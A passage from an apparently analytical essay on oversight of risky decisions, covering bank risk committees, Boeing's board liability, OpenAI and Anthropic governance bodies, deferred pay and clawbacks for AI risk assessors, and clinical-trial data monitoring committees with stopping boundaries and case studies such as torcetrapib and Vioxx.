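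Minton and colleagues interpret their result as showing that the experts acted for shareholders, who reasonably wanted more risk at the time. Experts who had made their careers in finance may also have shared the industry's assumptions about mortgage securities. Either way, expertise helps a director understand a risk but doesn't make her want less of it. Ellul and Yerramilli's index gave a bank credit for having a director with finance experience, but this was one of six features, and it may have contributed nothing or even worked against the other five.

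Research on risk committees is similarly divided. *Risk governance* found lower tail risk at banks whose boards had adopted risk appetite practices, but the risk committees that the Dodd-Frank Act required had no detectable effect on risk.

Such disagreements arise partly because the two kinds of study observe different companies. Comparisons across banks tend to overstate what a committee does, because a bank's existing caution can look like an effect of the committee, as with risk officers. Studies of a new law observe only companies that had not chosen to have a committee, and these have the most reason to comply in name only.

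Perhaps neither captures what matters most. Gow and colleagues also tested over a hundred features of corporate governance across many companies. They found that, for almost every outcome, adding these features to a model based on ordinary company characteristics did not improve its predictions. They acknowledge that they could use only features that are easy to measure. Databases record how many directors are independent, for example, but not whether any of them asked to see the raw data.

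### Boeing's missing safety committee

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law sets a low standard for board oversight. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996, shareholders who sue directors for poor oversight must show bad faith, either because the directors made no real effort to set up a system for reporting a central risk to the board or because they knowingly ignored what was reported. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let such a claim proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it.

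Boeing's shareholders made a similar claim after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let the main claim against the directors proceed. The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the audit committee concentrated on financial risk. It also alleged that the board set aside no regular time for safety, that no procedure required managers to bring safety problems to the board, and that employees' warnings had reached managers but not the board. Managers sometimes mentioned safety to the board, but the court held that occasional reports at management's discretion did not amount to a reporting system.

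The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, so the allegations never went to trial. By then Boeing had created a board committee for aerospace safety.

Not having a committee was legal, but it was evidence that the directors had made no serious attempt to inform themselves about the risk most likely to destroy the company. If a committee had met regularly and read management's reports, this part of the claim would probably have failed, even if the reports were badly wrong. Delaware law thus gives directors a strong reason to make sure they receive safety reports, but a much weaker reason to check whether the reports are accurate. Directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, not to passengers.

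### Boards at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given some power over the company to people without an ordinary shareholder's interest. The table compares three such arrangements, the first of which no longer exists.

| | OpenAI's nonprofit board, November 2023 | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, after October 2025 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
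| Who appoints its members | The board itself | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their successors |
| Who can remove them | The board itself | The Foundation's board | The trustees decide on renewal when short terms end; a large supermajority of shareholders can change the trust itself |
| What it can block | Anything the company does, since it controlled the company and could dismiss the chief executive | A model release | No release directly; it elects and removes directors |
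| Known use of the power | Dismissed the chief executive, who returned within days | No publicly confirmed block by late 2025 | Has appointed directors; no publicly known removal or blocked release by late 2025 |

OpenAI's board had an unusually strong formal position in 2023. It governed a nonprofit that controlled a profit-making subsidiary, and investors had no seat on the six-person board. On 17 November, four of the directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public almost no further explanation.

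More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many of them expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

Accounts differ on why OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board, and OpenAI's March 2024 summary of its findings attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said later that year that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board faced an extreme version of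 the information problem, and dismissal was one of the few tools it had. The episode shows that legal control over a company gives a board much less power when the staff can leave together and a rich partner will employ them. It does not show how the board would have handled a disputed release, since the board was not trying to stop one.

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI announced at the same time that the committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with any safety concerns.

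The October 2025 restructuring kept the committee and defined its powers more firmly. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the corporation and could appoint and remove its directors. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. This power is valuable because thresholds written in advance may miss a danger, and a biased risk estimate can fall below them.

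The committee is less independent in how its members are appointed and kept in office. When the restructuring took effect, the Foundation and the company had nearly the same directors. Kolter sat only on the Foundation's board, with a right to observe the company's board meetings, but his colleagues on the committee served on both. Most of the people who can replace the committee's members therefore also oversee the company's commercial results. The restructuring terms are meant to limit this conflict by requiring the company's directors to consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions.

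In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing confidentiality. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge the committee. A committee that has never halted a release may have received sound proposals or summaries that understated the risks.

Anthropic's trust is less directly involved in release decisions. Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, announced the trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they control a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors, and that number is due to rise to a majority. Under the version of Anthropic's safety framework that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether a model met the company's safeguards, then informed the board and the trust. A trustee could object, but to force a change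 the trust would have to act through the directors it had elected, or replace them.

That makes choosing directors its most important decision. Its first two appointments were Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both know how to run a technology company, but neither came from safety research. The banking studies give some reason to worry about directors with business-side expertise. However, those studies measured financial knowledge at banks, and directors can learn a new subject.

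A supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent, which further limits it as a safeguard. Anthropic describes this provision as a failsafe in case the arrangement works badly, and the required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. But shareholders would be most tempted to use it in a dispute over a costly delay, which is also when a trust without a financial stake would be most useful.

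## Deferred pay and clawbacks

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, many of the people who judge risk at an AI developer have a financial stake in a launch. Pay rules are meant to change what that stake rewards. An employer can postpone part of a bonus (deferral), cancel pay that it has promised but not yet handed over (malus), or recover pay that the employee already has (clawback). Malus is easier to use because the employer still holds the money, whereas a clawback may mean suing someone who has spent it.

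### A bonus paid now and a bonus paid later

Suppose the assessor from the earlier examples, whose model has a 3% risk of causing a catastrophe within a year, receives $100,000 if the model launches and nothing if it doesn't. An honest report would stop the launch, so she gains $100,000 by under-reporting the risk. If the company instead pays the bonus after five years and cancels it if the catastrophe occurs, she loses it 3% of the time, and her expected gain falls only to $97,000. The wait reduces the bonus's value to her more than the threat of forfeiture does. If she discounts future money at 10% a year, $97,000 in five years is worth about $60,000 to her now.

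Forfeiture has a larger effect when the harm is common. The right-hand column of the table shows the case where she conceals a fault that has a 40% chance of coming to light within five years.

| Expected gain from under-reporting | 3% catastrophe | 40% fault |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus paid at launch | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Bonus paid after five years, forfeited if the harm appears | $97,000 | $60,000 |
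| The same, discounted at 10% a year | $60,200 | $37,300 |
| Same pay whether or not the model launches | $0 | $0 |

These figures apply only if she knows the true risk. If she has persuaded herself that the risk of catastrophe is 0.6%, she expects forfeiture to cost her only $600. Deferral therefore works better against lying than against motivated reasoning, because it has the least effect on the assessor whose judgment is most distorted.

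Bigger penalties have the same weakness. Ignoring discounting, if she believed the risk of a catastrophe was 3%, it would have to cost her about $3.2 million on top of the lost bonus to make under-reporting unprofitable. If she believed the risk was 0.6%, it would have to cost her about $16.6 million. Few employees could pay either sum. Paying her the same whether or not the model launches avoids the problem, because she then gains nothing by under-reporting, whatever she believes the risk is.

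### The rules for banks and listed companies

British rules on deferred bonuses cover "material risk takers", the bank staff whose decisions can significantly affect the bank's risk. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, used to make higher-paid senior managers wait at least seven years for the last of their deferred bonus. The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) cut the minimum to four years for all material risk takers. Banks must defer 40% of a bonus up to £660,000 and 60% of anything above that.

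The PRA based the new period partly on an internal analysis of how long bad outcomes take to emerge. About 70% emerged within four years of the decision that caused them, but fewer than half within three. The PRA also wanted to bring British rules closer to those of other countries and help banks compete for staff.

The change in the payment schedule may matter as much as the shorter period. Some senior managers used to receive their first instalment only in the third year, but banks can now start paying after one year. If a senior manager earns a £1 million bonus, the bank must now defer £468,000. If it pays that in equal annual instalments, it can cancel only the remaining £117,000 after three years. Under the old rules, it would have deferred £600,000 and could still have cancelled £480,000 after three years. By the PRA's figures, more than half of bad outcomes take longer than that to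 surface.

A bank has to use clawback to recover money it has already paid out. British rules allow this for seven to ten years after the award in cases of severe underperformance. The PRA also expects banks to freeze payments to anyone under investigation, and it now requires them to consider cutting the pay of more senior managers.

The European Union's Capital Requirements Directive sets similar minimums. Banks must defer at least 40% of a risk taker's bonus for four to five years, and at least 60% when the bonus is especially large. For senior managers at significant banks, the deferral must last at least five years, which is now longer than the British minimum.

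The EU and the UK also have a separate rule for control staff, such as risk and compliance officers. Banks must pay them for meeting the objectives of their own function, regardless of how well the business areas they check perform. This comes close to the last row of the table, but their pay can still depend on the bank's profit. At least half of a British risk taker's bonus must be in shares or similar instruments, and a chief risk officer who holds the bank's shares gains when the whole bank does well.

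American rules focus on accounting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recover bonuses from chief executives and chief financial officers when misconduct led a company to restate its accounts. In 2009, the SEC first used this power against an executive whom it had accused of no other violation. By September 2011 it had won only five such cases, although companies restated their accounts hundreds of times a year.

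Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2022, a listed company that has to restate its accounts must take back any bonus that its executive officers received in the previous three years because of the accounting error, whether or not anyone was at fault. The rule does not cover privately held companies, or executives whose risk estimates were badly wrong if the company's accounts were correct.

In Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress also told six agencies to jointly regulate incentive pay at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. In 2024 four of them, including the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), re-proposed a 2016 text that would have made the largest institutions defer at least 60% of senior executives' incentive pay. The SEC and the Federal Reserve did not join. Reed's *Withdrawal of Proposed Rules* (2025) explained that the proposal never reached the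 Federal Register because all six agencies had to approve it. The FDIC withdrew its support in March 2025, and that September The Advisors' Blog's *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025) reported that the rule had moved to the government's long-term agenda.

### How delay affects careful work

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper tested several pay schemes on 206 loan officers from Indian banks, whose median experience was ten years. The officers reviewed real small-business loan applications that a lender had already processed. Because the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid, they could pay officers for results straight away.

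The basic scheme paid loan officers 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for rejecting an application. A stricter scheme charged officers 100 rupees for each default. This penalty made them 11 percentage points less likely to approve a bad loan and raised the lender's profit by roughly $150 to $175 per approved loan. A third scheme paid officers for every approval, whether or not the borrower repaid, and approvals rose by about 8 percentage points.

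Officers also rated each applicant's credit risk. These ratings did not affect pay, and the researchers reminded officers that nobody administering the experiment would review the ratings, but officers who earned money for approvals still rated applicants as safer. The inflation is up to 0.16 standard deviations in the paper's detailed results, although its introduction gives 0.3. Cole and colleagues could not tell whether officers looked less hard for bad signs, wanted their ratings to match their approvals, or preferred to think well of loans they were going to approve. A bank that relied on these ratings would have thought its worse loans were safer. An AI developer that rewards launches runs the same risk with its assessors' estimates.

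The researchers then delayed some payments by 90 days. In these sessions, officers paid three rupees for each extra section of a loan file they read. Under the stricter scheme with immediate payment, they bought about 1.2 more sections per application than under the basic scheme. With delayed payment, they bought about half a section fewer. Delay also weakened the harmful incentive somewhat, since officers paid for approvals made more profitable loans when they had to wait for the money.

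A bank defers bonuses so it can first see how its loans or trades turn out. In the experiment, the basic and stricter schemes already tied pay to whether borrowers repaid, so delaying pay under them did not make it more accurate. The result therefore reflects the drawback of deferral without its main benefit. That drawback could be larger over four years than over 90 days, though people may treat a few hours' pay differently from a large bonus.

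In a version of the experiment resembling clawback, officers began each session with 200 rupees that they could lose through bad decisions. They seemed to examine files a little more carefully, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the effect on profit was modest. The researchers note that officers in a real bank may also risk their careers, a risk the experiment captured only in part.

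### Bank chiefs who kept their shares

Supporters of deferral expect people to look harder for danger when their own wealth stays at risk for years. Chief executives of American banks were in that position before the financial crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied 95 banks and found that the median chief executive held shares and options worth $35.6 million at the end of 2006, about eight times a year's pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held more than $1 billion and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers more than $900 million.

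Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did no better in the crisis, and some evidence suggests they did worse. When a chief executive's potential gain from a 1% rise in the share price was one standard deviation larger, the bank's share return from July 2007 to December 2008 was 9.6 percentage points lower. The percentage of the bank's shares that the chief executive owned had no significant link to returns. Large cash bonuses, which critics of bank pay often blame for the crisis, also had no significant link after adjusting for the bank's size and other characteristics.

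Bank chief executives did not sell their shares ahead of the 2008 crash, and they lost enormous sums. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the executives took risks they thought would benefit shareholders and did not see the losses coming. The assessor who believes her own 0.6% risk estimate similarly does not expect the harm to happen.

This argument has limits. Many of these executives had already taken large sums out of their banks in cash bonuses and share sales, so only part of their wealth was at risk. Their wealth also depended on the share price, which rose with profits for years before the losses arrived. A bonus tied to whether particular loans went bad would have given them a more specific reason to examine those loans.

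### Clawbacks can move the problem elsewhere

Before the SEC's rule, many American companies adopted clawbacks voluntarily. *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2012) compared adopters, of which there were 343 according to a summary by HKUST (2012), with other companies over time. Adopters became less likely to restate their accounts, and the drop was significantly larger than at companies without clawbacks. Auditors also charged adopters lower fees and finished their reports sooner.

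Companies that adopted clawbacks had previously been no less likely than others to misstate their accounts. This counts against the explanation that honest companies adopt clawbacks to advertise their honesty, just as cautious banks may appoint strong risk officers. More troublingly, executives may have become more reluctant to admit errors, since a restatement could now cost them money. Auditors may also have found fewer mistakes because they trusted the new policy and checked less.

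Later work suggests that some executives responded to clawbacks by changing how they reached profit targets. A manager can adjust accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, or change the business itself, for example by cutting research spending. Accountants call the second approach real earnings management, and it does not lead to a restatement because the accounts describe it correctly. *Clawback provision adoption, corporate governance, and investment decisions* cites a 2015 study by the same four researchers, which found that companies with clawbacks manipulated their estimates less but used more real earnings management, with no fall in the total. *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on bank loan contracting* (Chan, Chen and Chen, 2013) also reports that clawbacks reduced accounting manipulation but led managers to cut research to meet their targets.

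A clawback at an AI developer could have similar effects. If a "serious incident" cancelled the safety team's bonuses, the team would have a reason to classify incidents as minor. If a failed test cancelled them, the team would have a reason to choose easier tests, which it could do without misreporting any results.

### How employers respond to a pay rule

Employers can also adapt to a pay rule. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, model a bank whose shareholders write the pay contracts and want risks that are bad for society, because they expect a government rescue if the bank fails. If regulators require bonuses to be deferred, the shareholders can raise salaries or change the size of the bonus so that taking risks is still worthwhile for staff.

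In the model, mandatory deferral makes any incentive contract more expensive for shareholders. It reduces risk only if it raises the cost of rewarding risky behavior more than the cost of rewarding prudence. Moderate deferral reliably reduces risk when employees have attractive offers elsewhere. A bank that has to match a rival's offer cannot easily shrink the pay package, so postponing part of it puts more of the employee's money at risk. When employees have poor alternatives, the result depends on how quickly bad decisions become apparent. A required delay far longer than shareholders would have chosen always increases risk.

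Hoffmann and colleagues therefore prefer requiring shareholders to put up more of their own money, which gives them a reason to want caution and to write contracts that reward it. Their argument is theoretical and depends on shareholders wanting too much risk. It has less force where a company's owners want an accurate estimate but employ someone with a personal reason to skew it.

### Pay for risk assessors at AI developers

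AI developers already defer a lot of pay, because technology companies commonly grant employees shares that become theirs over about four years. But these shares gain value when the company does, and a successful launch can raise the company's value even if the risk estimate behind the launch was inaccurate. In this respect, an assessor with a large shareholding resembles the bank chiefs of 2006. Employees may also be able to sell their shares before any harm appears. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to outside investors.

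The threat of losing shares can even discourage former assessors from speaking up about problems they saw. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never done this, and it dropped the provision.

Malus would add little protection against the worst outcomes, because a disaster that destroyed the company would make its shares worthless anyway. Clawback might also fail, since a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to collect from and no court to order repayment. For harms that a company would survive, it is hard to decide how long pay should remain at risk. The PRA could examine past cases to see when bad banking decisions came to light, but frontier AI has no comparable record.

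Competition for staff both supports and weakens the case for deferred pay. AI researchers have excellent offers elsewhere, and Hoffmann and colleagues expect moderate deferral to work under that condition. But a rival can hire an assessor and replace any pay she forfeits by leaving. British bank rules cover these buy-outs, whereas one AI developer's pay policy does not bind another.

The control-staff rule probably transfers to AI developers better than deferral does. A developer could pay its assessors in cash, or in shares with a value fixed in advance, and let someone outside the product teams decide their bonuses and promotions. This would be expensive, because assessors would want compensation for giving up shares in a fast-growing company. They would also still have friends, careers and hopes tied to the launch.

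The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 and signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among others, treats suitable incentives and enough independence for risk assessors as signs of a healthy risk culture. It doesn't set pay rules, leaving developers to choose the incentives.

A developer could also pay assessors for accuracy. One method, the quadratic scoring rule, starts with a fixed bonus and deducts a share equal to the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). On average, an assessor earns most by reporting the probability she believes. With a $100,000 bonus, however, reporting 0.6% when the true risk is 3% costs her only about $58 on average, because both forecasts are nearly right in almost every year. For a more common event, such as outsiders breaking a model's safeguards within three months,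 reporting 6% when the true chance is 30% would cost her an average of $5,760. Accuracy pay can therefore reward honest forecasts of frequent, observable failures, but for a rare catastrophe, almost any bonus for launching would exceed what an assessor loses by understating the risk.

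## Data monitoring committees in clinical trials

Clinical trials use a safeguard that does not depend on pay. The company, which hopes its drug works, cannot see how the drug is doing until the trial ends. A data monitoring committee of outside experts reviews the results as they accumulate and advises the company whether to continue the trial.

A typical trial randomly assigns patients to the new drug or to a control group, which gets a placebo or an existing treatment. Patients and doctors usually don't know who is getting which, an arrangement called blinding. But someone has to compare the groups before the trial ends, in case the drug is killing people. In 1967 an advisory group to the US National Heart Institute recommended formal committees for this job because it thought people closely involved in designing and running a trial could not be fully objective about its early results.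 Drug companies began using such committees more often in the 1990s.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the country. Its final guidance on data monitoring committees is *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). As of July 2026, FDA still listed the draft replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), as neither final nor in effect. Both documents are advisory. The law requires a committee only for certain emergency trials in which patients cannot give consent, though the draft strongly recommends one whenever patients risk death or serious illness.

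### From charter to recommendation

The company running the trial, called the sponsor, should agree a charter with the committee before anyone analyses interim results, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter covers what data the committee will see, when it will meet, who may attend, how it will keep results confidential and what it may recommend. It also includes the statistical criteria for stopping the trial early. If the sponsor could set these criteria after seeing the results, it could choose ones that its drug would pass. Similarly, FDA advises that the committee should have no role in redesigning the trial once it has seen how the groups compare.

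The sponsor usually appoints the committee's members, sometimes together with a steering committee that includes the trial's investigators. Most members are doctors who know the disease, and at least one should be a statistician. Apart from their fee, they should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or with its direct competitors, who might gain if the drug failed. The FDA also advises against appointing people known for strong views on the treatment, which it calls an intellectual conflict of interest.

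Conflict-of-interest rules that are too strict would exclude the people who know most. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, points out that scientists with more experience in a field are more likely to have some connection with any given trial in it. Some critics want a public body, rather than the trial's sponsor, to choose the committee's members. Ellenberg doubts that a single organisation could find suitable experts for every industry trial, and suggests that the FDA could instead vet the sponsor's choices, as it already vets its own advisers.

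Someone also has to compare the groups using patient records, and that person learns which group is doing better. The FDA considers results unblinded even if the groups are labeled only A and B. It therefore recommends that an independent statistician with no say in changes to the trial prepare the comparison. The statistician supports the committee but is not a member.

Ellenberg gives an example of how knowing the interim results can cast doubt on a statistician's advice. A trial is testing whether a drug improves heart failure when a trial of a similar drug reports that it saves lives but does little for heart failure. The first trial's sponsor may then want to make survival the main outcome. If the trial's own statistician joins that discussion already knowing that survival favors the drug, outsiders may wonder whether he would have subtly discouraged the change if the results had been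 unfavorable. Having an independent statistician analyze the interim results avoids this problem, but that person may know the trial less well. Alternatively, the trial's own statistician can analyze them, and another who hasn't seen them can be brought in if the design has to change.

Committee meetings have an open session and a closed session. In the open session, members can talk to the sponsor and the investigators about recruitment, dropouts and late data, but not about how the groups compare. Only the members and the statistician who prepared the results attend the closed session. The members see data on benefits as well as harms, because they can't judge whether a side effect is acceptable without knowing what patients gain.

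The committee then usually recommends continuing the trial as designed. Its written report can be a single sentence saying so, which reveals almost nothing to the sponsor about how the drug is doing. If the committee recommends changing or stopping the trial, it should reveal only as much data as the sponsor needs to make a reasonable decision.

The sponsor decides whether to follow the committee's recommendation. However, FDA asks sponsors to report every safety-related recommendation and may request the committee's records after the trial. A sponsor that ignored a warning would therefore leave evidence for the agency that decides whether it can sell the drug. Directors at an AI developer have no equivalent reason to expect that a regulator will later read the advice they overruled.

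The committee is only partly independent of the sponsor. It has better access to the results than the sponsor does, which is rare among the safeguards discussed so far, but the sponsor picks and pays its members. Hinga, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials*, interviewed 22 people who had served on these committees. Most had joined through invitations or recommendations from colleagues, often from researchers or sponsors they respected or had worked with before, which made the committees seem like closed clubs. Only one had received training for the role. Committee charters are often not public, so outsiders may be unable to check which rules a committee followed.

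### Stopping boundaries

The more often a committee checks a trial's results, the more likely it is to mistake chance for a real effect. Statisticians often summarise the difference between two groups as z, the difference divided by the typical size of a difference due to chance. If a drug has no effect, z will be above 1.96 or below -1.96 only 5% of the time, and researchers commonly treat a result that extreme as significant. But if a committee looked five times at equal intervals and stopped the trial the first time z was that extreme, it would wrongly stop about 14% of trials of drugs that have no effect.

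Stopping boundaries correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. One widely used set comes from Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming (1979). If a committee plans K equally spaced looks, z must exceed C√(K/k) at look k, where C is the constant that keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. For five looks, C is about 2.04.

Suppose a trial has two groups of equal size and the committee reviews the data after every 50 deaths. If deaths are rare, z is roughly the difference in deaths between the groups divided by the square root of the total number of deaths.

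| Look | Total deaths so far | z needed to stop | Equivalent p-value | Smallest split of deaths that stops the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 42 to 8 |
| 2 | 100 | 3.23 | 0.001 | 67 to 33 |
| 3 | 150 | 2.63 | 0.008 | 92 to 58 |
| 4 | 200 | 2.28 | 0.023 | 117 to 83 |
| 5 | 250 | 2.04 | 0.041 | 142 to 108 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug does nothing. The required gap is 34 deaths at every look, which is a very large imbalance among 50 deaths but a moderate one among 250. This makes stopping very hard early in the trial, when a few deaths can swing the result. The final test is only slightly harder to pass than it would be if nobody had looked at the data earlier.

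Committees usually ask for less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, because continuing a trial of a harmful drug harms its patients. Evidence of benefit also has to be strong enough to persuade doctors to change how they treat people, whereas a drug that is not yet on sale can stay off the market. In the example, a committee that stopped for harm at a p-value below 0.01 would need a split of only 35 to 15 at the first look.

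A lower bar for harm produces more false alarms, and it isn't always appropriate. FDA notes that when a drug seems to be working but a possible side effect has appeared, it may be better to continue the trial until the committee can measure the side effect precisely.

Committees treat stopping boundaries as guidelines. If a drug passes the boundary for benefit just as an unexpected safety problem appears, the committee would have a good reason to continue the trial and learn more. Ellenberg is less sympathetic to members who ignore a boundary only because they doubt the benefit is that large. She thinks they should have asked for a stricter boundary at the start.

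### Torcetrapib and the ILLUMINATE trial

In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a drug that raised HDL, or "good" cholesterol. Many researchers expected raising HDL to prevent heart attacks. The ILLUMINATE trial gave about 15,000 patients at high risk of heart disease a statin, a standard cholesterol drug, either alone or with torcetrapib. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter et al., 2007) reported that after a year, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL, the harmful kind, had fallen by 25% in patients taking torcetrapib.

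On 30 November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive told investors that torcetrapib was among the most important compounds of its generation. Two days later, Pfizer learned that the monitoring committee had counted 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 in the control group, and recommended stopping the trial. Pfizer ended all development of the drug within a day, after reportedly spending about $800 million on it.

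The difference of 31 deaths, divided by the square root of 133, gives a z of about 2.7 and a p-value of about 0.007. Barter and colleagues report that the trial's preset limit was a p-value below 0.01 for deaths from any cause, which this result crossed. Patients had been in the trial for about a year and a half, roughly a third of the planned time. If torcetrapib had saved lives by the same margin, an O'Brien-Fleming boundary with five looks would have required the trial to continue, because z must reach 4.56 at the first look and 3.23 at the second.

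By the time Pfizer saw the death figures, outsiders had already applied a rule chosen in advance, so nobody at the company could argue month after month for waiting. An executive watching the deaths accumulate could have said that the 31 excess deaths among 15,000 people might be due to chance, and that the drug was changing cholesterol as the company had hoped.

Pfizer might have acted the same way without a committee, because deaths are hard to explain away and a company that concealed them would have faced regulators and lawsuits. But the chief executive's optimism two days earlier suggests that the blinding worked, and it spared Pfizer's managers from judging weak early evidence against a drug they badly wanted to succeed.

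### VIGOR, LIGHT and a funder in the room

The VIGOR trial compared Merck's painkiller Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, mainly to find out whether Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems. According to NPR's later account of the monitoring committee's work, by November 1999, 79 patients taking Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 taking naproxen. By the same rough calculation, z was about 3.5, a stronger signal than the one that ended ILLUMINATE. The committee let the trial continue to its planned end in 2000. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a different trial found that it caused more heart attacks and strokes than a placebo.

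The committee's chair had financial ties to Merck. Ellenberg writes that the discovery of these ties surely added to a widespread belief, fair or not, that he had examined the safety data less rigorously than he otherwise would have, perhaps subconsciously. This would be motivated reasoning, and nobody can establish from the outside whether it happened.

There are other explanations for the committee's decision. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the difference could have meant that naproxen protected the heart, as Merck later argued. The trial was also designed to study stomach problems, and the committee didn't ask Merck for a plan to analyse heart problems until the trial was nearly over. Unlike ILLUMINATE's committee, which had a limit for deaths to apply, VIGOR's committee had to interpret an unexpected result without an agreed test, which is when a member's sympathies have the most influence.

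Public funders can put pressure on committees too. The Women's Health Initiative was a set of large American trials, including trials of hormone replacement therapy. Staff of the government institute that funded it saw the interim results and joined the committee's discussions. They refused to let members discuss recommendations in private and, Ellenberg reports, at times pressed members on what to recommend. Outside experts who depend on the same agency for research grants may be reluctant to resist such pressure. The institute later allowed sessions without its staff.

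Orexigen, the sponsor of the LIGHT trial, obtained the interim results and published them. The trial was testing whether its weight-loss drug Contrave increased heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in about 8,900 patients. The FDA wanted early evidence that the drug was not very dangerous before approving it, so the trial's leaders agreed to release an interim analysis to a few people for that purpose. In that analysis, patients taking Contrave had 35 such events and those taking a placebo had 59. More than 100 people eventually had access to the figures. In March 2015 Orexigen disclosed them in a securities filing, in connection with a patent, and its share price jumped.

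The apparent benefit faded in the next batch of events, with 55 in the Contrave group and 43 in the placebo group. That brought the totals to 90 and 102, a difference that chance could easily explain. The first result had a z of about 2.5, which passes the usual threshold of 1.96 but falls far short of an O'Brien-Fleming boundary for such an early analysis. The trial's academic leaders recommended ending it because the disclosure had compromised it, so it never produced the definitive safety result it was designed for.

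### Early stopping, registration and exaggerated results

LIGHT illustrates a more general problem. A trial's estimate of a drug's benefit fluctuates as data come in, and a committee is most likely to stop for benefit when the estimate happens to be high. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the completed trials found that a treatment cut the risk of a bad outcome by 20%, the stopped ones would typically report a cut of about 43%. The exaggeration was largest in trials with few events, and it occurred whether or not the trial had a formal stopping rule.

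Ellenberg describes the objections to this finding. Trials that stop early for benefit are bound to show larger effects than trials that don't, so comparing the two makes the bias look bigger than it is. Critics say the true bias is small and statisticians can correct for it. They also question whether it is ethical to withhold a life-saving treatment from the control group just to get a more precise estimate. The ethical objection seems right when the evidence for benefit is overwhelming. But a sponsor can also profit from stopping early because it can sell the drug sooner, and a strict stopping boundary makes it harder for the sponsor to present that interest as concern for patients.

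Stopping boundaries prevent researchers from ending a trial at a convenient moment, but researchers could still pick whichever outcome looked best and report it as the main one. A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and hospital visits, and one of these will often improve by chance. Trial registration makes researchers state their main outcome publicly before they have results.

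*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. All had funding from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which had put pressure on the Women's Health Initiative committee. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, when researchers began registering trials on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, only two (8%) did. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so without registration many more might have claimed success.

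The change is large, but registration may not explain all of it. Treatment of heart disease had improved by 2000, which left less room for a new drug to help. Registration also began gradually, as leading medical journals did not require it until 2005. Still, the shares of trials that had industry funding or used a placebo do not account for the change. The results suggest that many earlier researchers, most of them presumably sincere, had been choosing the outcomes that made their treatments look good.

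### Whether committees change decisions

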